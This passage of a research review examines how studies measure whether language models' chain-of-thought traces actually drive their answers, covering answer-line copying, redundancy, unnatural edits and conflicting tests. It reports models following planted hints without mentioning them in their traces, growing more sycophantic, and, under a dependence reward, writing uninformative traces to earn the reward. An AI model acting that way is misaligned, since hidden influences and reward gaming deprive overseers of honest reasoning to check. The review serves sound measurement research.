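| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2 | 5 |

The effect of the reasoning's quality depended on whether the answer line was correct. When the line was correct, corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy by only 1–5 points, and the paper concludes from this that the quality of the reasoning matters far less than the answer line. But when the line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one, so the models did not ignore the steps.

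The next table shows how a wrong answer line after correct reasoning affected other models.

| Model | Accuracy with a correct line (%) | Accuracy with a wrong line (%) | Gave the wrong answer from the line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97 | 28 | 63 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 33 | 0 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 99 | 2 | 98 |
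| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 27 | 73 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 85 | 39 | 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96 | 94 | 1 |

Most of the small models followed the wrong line, while the 32-billion-parameter model almost never did. The answer line was more emphatic for some models than for others, so the rows are not all comparable. With the plain version, the Qwen2.5 models followed the wrong line 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The 100% for Qwen2.5-7B includes answers with the right digits but the wrong sign. Without those it is 30%, though the model gave no correct answers either way.

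The small models could use the reasoning when it came without an answer line. Qwen2.5-3B solved 58% of one set of problems from such solutions, compared with 6% from the question alone. The models also did not copy every answer in the prompt. When Garcia put the wrong answer in a header before the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave that answer only 2% of the time.

Garcia applies this criticism to the method of Lanham and colleagues, but it better fits tests that use a finished trace. In their adding-mistakes test, the model continued the reasoning after the mistake and wrote its own ending, though it may still have copied its answer from that ending.

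### Writing a trace and reading one

A model that copies the last line of a finished trace may still have needed the earlier steps to write that line. When Garcia made Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answer after the first step, they gave the right answer on only about 4% of the problems they eventually solved, so they were working out the answer as they wrote. Yet when Garcia added a line with a wrong answer to Qwen2.5-3B's own correct solutions, the model followed that line 69% of the time.

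Early answers are rare here, but this can be consistent with the studies of long traces, in which the answer often settles well before the end. Suppose a short trace reaches its answer in the last of four steps, while a long one reaches it in step 30 of 100 and the remaining steps only check it. The model had not reached the answer after the first step in either case, but 70% of the long trace comes after the answer has settled.

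The questions also differ. DeepSeek-R1 could often answer MMLU questions immediately, because it only had to pick an option and probably knew many of the facts. Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a number, which it could rarely do without steps. The reasoning models that Zhai and colleagues tested could often answer GSM8K questions after only one step, and they may not have needed that step.

### Questions the model can answer without the trace

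A model that can answer from the question alone may keep its answer however badly researchers damage the trace. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) raises this objection to the tests of Lanham and colleagues. Reasoning improved accuracy only slightly on most of the tasks in those tests, so they could not show whether an answer came from the trace or the question.

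An average over all questions can understate how much a model depends on its trace on the questions where it needs one. Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 questions without a trace, and corrupting the trace changes 10 answers, all among the other 20 questions. Measured dependence is 10% overall but 50% on the questions the model can't answer without a trace.

Garcia would interpret the effects of corruption only if accuracy is clearly higher with the trace than without it. This rule prevents some false conclusions, but it would also exclude tasks such as LogiQA, where the trace changed many answers but hardly affected accuracy. Comparing the answers to each question with and without the trace is more informative than comparing overall accuracy.

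Researchers can look separately at the questions that the model gets wrong without a reasoning trace. Garcia did this with Qwen2.5-32B, which could answer 30% of the problems directly. On the other 70 problems, it followed the wrong answer line once, so its resistance did not come only from knowing the answers. Selecting questions this way requires several samples per question, because a single wrong answer may be due to chance. These samples must also contain no written reasoning, which closing the thinking block does not guarantee.

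### Redundancy

Deleting a step may change nothing because another step contains the same result. Suppose a problem asks for the cost of 17 notebooks at £14 each and a pen at £9, and a model writes:

1. 17 × 14 = 238.
2. So the notebooks cost £238.
3. I now need to add the price of the pen.

Suppose also that, without writing anything, the model can add 238 and 9 but usually cannot multiply 17 by 14. The figures below for its confidence in the correct answer, £247, are invented.

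| Steps kept | Confidence |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 |
| Steps 2 and 3 | 0.90 |
| Steps 1 and 3 | 0.90 |
| Step 3 | 0.20 |

Deleting step 1 or step 2 has no effect, so a test of single steps would call both unnecessary. Deleting both lowers confidence by 0.70. The Shapley value of step 1 averages its effect with and without step 2:

½ [(0.90 − 0.20) + (0.90 − 0.90)] = 0.35

Step 2 gets the same value, so the two steps share the credit equally. An exact calculation requires testing every combination of steps, and 20 steps have more than a million combinations. In practice, researchers have to sample combinations or delete steps in groups.

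Garcia's results suggest that real solutions contain a lot of redundancy. With the answer line removed, corrupting any single third of the solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by at most 6 points, although the whole solution contributed 90 points. The model could apparently reconstruct what it needed from the question and the other two thirds.

Nikankin and colleagues found a similar problem when they altered single steps in reasoning models' traces. They deleted a step, replaced it with filler, reworded it or replaced it with an averaged version. The outcomes of all four changes correlated strongly, which they attribute to redundancy. Rewording keeps a step's meaning and deletion removes it, so a test that cannot distinguish between them reveals little about what the step contributed.

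*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes a test that replaces a step with a corrupted one and has the model write the rest again several times. A step scores high if the model then usually fails. After the researchers removed dispensable steps from the traces for ten questions, the remaining steps averaged 0.88, compared with 0.41 for the full traces. Part of this rise is automatic, because removing low-scoring steps raises the average.

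A model can also restate deleted information later in its reasoning. In the blackmail traces that Macar and colleagues studied, every type of sentence seemed about equally important until they accounted for this. The model can also use a deleted fact without restating it, by recalling it from its weights.

### Unnatural text

An edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model may react to that strangeness rather than to the missing or altered reasoning. For example, when Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of the correct number on 94 of 100 problems. Corrupting the last third of these solutions raised its accuracy from 6% to 16%, presumably because it disrupted the sentence that caused the errors.

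A more neutral sentence worked better, but accuracy was only 27%, compared with 61% with the original answer line. Garcia therefore looked at the 76 problems the model solved in both formats. On these, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 without it. This supports the main result, although the 76 problems are probably easier than the rest.

Unnatural text can also make a model look less dependent on its written reasoning than it is, as handwritten sentences did in the blackmail scenarios. Macar and colleagues also had an agent write sentences while checking the probability the model assigned to the words. The agent's sentences still had less effect than the model's own, so choosing likely words does not solve the problem.

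The direction of the bias may depend on the task. On MATH problems, models continued as if nothing had been inserted after 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of their own. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on its context. But the average immediate effect was slightly larger for the models' own sentences, so neither kind clearly had the stronger effect.

Cutting a trace avoids inserting strange text. *LIFT* (2025) presents a training method based on altered steps and uses cuts as an independent check for this reason. However, a cut can leave an argument unfinished, which is also unusual. Another option is to make a harmless edit by the same method for comparison. For example, if a language model rewrites a sentence to include a mistake, it can also rewrite the sentence without one. Only the difference between the two effects is evidence that the mistake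 mattered.

### Disagreement between tests

Different tests can give the same model very different scores. Parcalabescu and Frank applied eight existing tests to eleven open models on five tasks, with 100 questions per task. The table shows the percentage of traces that passed each of Lanham and colleagues' tests on e-SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

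| Model | Cutting the trace | Adding mistakes | Filler tokens | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 53 | 58 | 57 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 13 | 25 | 67 |
| Falcon-7B | 1 | 5 | 0 | 99 |
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, never changed its answer. It therefore completely failed the three tests that a model passes by changing its answer, and got a perfect score on the rewording test, which a model passes by keeping its answer.

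The scores for cutting and rewording add up to between 89 and 105 for ten of the eleven models, so both tests seem to have largely measured how readily a model changes its answer, scored in opposite directions. The models were also close to guessing on e-SNLI, where their accuracy with reasoning was 32–42% and chance is 33%, so many of the changes may have been random. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests three times on another task, the results varied considerably between runs.

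Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all such tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together when its input changes. The tests do not examine the internal process that produced the answer. A model could use separate internal mechanisms for its answers and explanations and still give consistent outputs, so the researchers consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

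"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" introduces CC-SHAP, which uses Shapley values to compare how much each word of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It requires no edits and gives a score from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two sets of contributions match. The paper acknowledges that CC-SHAP still measures self-consistency.

Passing these tests does not prove faithfulness, but calling them measures of "self-consistency" understates what a well-controlled edit to the trace can show. If researchers hold the question fixed, change one number in the trace and get the answer that the new number implies, they have shown that the text affects the answer. Passing is probably not necessary for faithfulness either, since post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate.

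Some results conflict because the tests measure different things. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models and found that when a planted hint changed a model's answer, the trace didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. These traces count as unfaithful under the hint test, but many of them passed the filler or unlearning test. Both results can be correct, because a trace can affect the answer and still leave out one of the reasons for it.

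To test this, Zaman and Srivastava took traces written in response to the hint and gave them to the model with the original, unhinted question:

indirect effect = p(hinted answer | question, hinted trace) − p(hinted answer | question, original trace)

For the hint that a professor favoured an option, the effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three tasks, even though the traces did not mention the hint. The hint therefore influenced the answer partly through the trace.

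Zaman and Srivastava call many of these traces incomplete rather than unfaithful. As evidence, they show that a model is more likely to mention the hint at least once if it writes several traces. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, the probability rose to almost 0.9 with 16 traces. But if each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability would also be about 0.9:

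1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but it doesn't show that a trace that leaves the hint out is merely a shortened account. The language model that checked for mentions found only 31% of those the researchers found by hand. The results of the other two tests still held when the researchers kept only traces with no words from the hint.

Human judgements do not settle which test is right. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic measures with people's labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of faithful and unfaithful traces. The measures scored 0.63–0.67 when the model's answer was correct. None did detectably better than chance when the answer was wrong, which was the case for 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful. A language model acting as a judge scored higher,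 with 0.83 on correct answers and 0.68 on wrong ones.

Many studies use only questions the model answered correctly, so their results may not carry over to its mistakes. Because people cannot see how a model reached its answer, they may have labelled traces unfaithful when the reasoning merely looked bad. The judge could have reacted to the same flaws, so its higher scores may reflect agreement with people about which reasoning looks plausible.

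### Dependence as a training target

A measure of dependence can become misleading once developers train a model to score well on it. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle. They rewarded one version of the model only for correct answers in the required format. Other versions also received a reward based on how much their answers depended on the trace. The table shows the results on five other kinds of puzzle, and how often the model's trace acknowledged a planted hint that had changed its answer.

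| Training reward | Average trace length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Acknowledged the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,331 | 37.0 | 20.2 |
| Correct answers only | 1,890 | 41.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct answers and sensitivity to cuts | 350 | 34.2 | 4.8 |
| Correct answers and sensitivity to mistakes | 754 | 43.0 | 16.1 |
| Correct answers and sensitivity to scrambling | 1,762 | 46.8 | 34.0 |

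When Yu and colleagues rewarded a model for changing its answer after they cut its reasoning trace, it wrote short traces with little useful information. Only 27% of them explicitly derived the final answer. The researchers suggest that a model with an uninformative trace has to guess more, so its answer is more likely to change wherever they cut the trace. It can then earn the reward without reasoning any better.

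Rewarding the model for changing its answer when a mistake was inserted into its reasoning taught it to do less of the checking that makes long traces useful. A model that notices the mistake and corrects it keeps its original answer and loses the reward. After this training, 12% of traces contained words such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 18% after training on correct answers alone. On a number puzzle, 31% of steps were trial calculations, compared with 80%. Accuracy did not fall on the standard puzzles.

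These comparisons may exaggerate the harm. Following earlier work, Yu and colleagues weighted the older measures at 1.0 in training, but they weighted their own at 0.3. They found that lowering the weight did not improve accuracy for the mistake reward, but they report no such check for cuts.

Their own measure, CRoS, scrambles the order of the steps and keeps their content. A frozen copy of the original model then calculates how much less likely the answer has become:

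score = ℓ(original trace) − average ℓ(scrambled traces)

Here, ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If ℓ is −0.1 for the original trace and −0.5 and −0.7 for two scrambled traces, the score is 0.5.

To compare the measures, Yu and colleagues inserted a sentence that revealed the answer at different points in a trace. The score for cuts ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the score for mistakes from 0.36 to 0.54, and the CRoS score from 0.07 to 0.12. They conclude that CRoS is more stable, but the scales differ, and relative to its size the CRoS score varied more than the score for mistakes. The score for cuts should also change with the position of the answer, because the steps after the answer are no longer necessary.

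Scrambling can also move a stated answer away from the end of the trace, where Garcia found that small models rely on it most. It gives a low score to a trace whose steps are all necessary but can come in any order, such as a list of separate facts.

The model trained with CRoS was also more sycophantic, meaning here more inclined to adopt a planted hint, scoring 0.22 compared with 0.14 for the model trained only on correct answers. If these scores are the share of questions on which a hint changed the answer, the CRoS model followed a hint without acknowledging it on about 14% of questions, and the other model on about 11%. A model can therefore acknowledge hints at a higher rate and still follow more of them without saying so. The CRoS model was also less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning may give the answer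 it reached there even when it should give none.

### Controls for a sound study

Garcia proposes three requirements for studies that corrupt traces: test the model on the question alone, record where the trace states the answer, and corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. The table extends these requirements and adds controls for the other problems.

| Control | What it guards against |
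|---|---|
| Collect several no-CoT answers to each question, and check that the model wrote no reasoning | Mistaking knowledge of the answer for independence from the trace |
| Repeat the test without the stated answer, using more than one replacement sentence | Mistaking copying for use of the reasoning |
| Alter every part of the trace, both separately and in combination | Overlooking steps that contain the same information |
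| Make a harmless edit by the same method, or use text the model wrote itself | Mistaking a reaction to strange text for dependence |
| Sample repeatedly from the unaltered trace | Counting random changes of answer as effects |
| Read what the model writes after the edit | Confusing a corrected mistake with an ignored one |
| Shuffle the answer options | Mistaking a preference for one letter for a stable answer |
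| Report questions the model got wrong separately | Assuming that results for correct answers apply to mistakes |
| Use a separate measure to evaluate a model trained on a dependence score | Rewarding tricks that raise the score |

Not every study needs all of these checks. Letter preferences do not matter if the model has to produce a number, and there is no continuation to read if the model is forced to answer immediately. No-CoT answers and repeated samples are useful in nearly every design, and neither requires editing the trace. The no-CoT answers show how many answers could have changed because of the trace, and the repeated samples show how many would have changed by chance.
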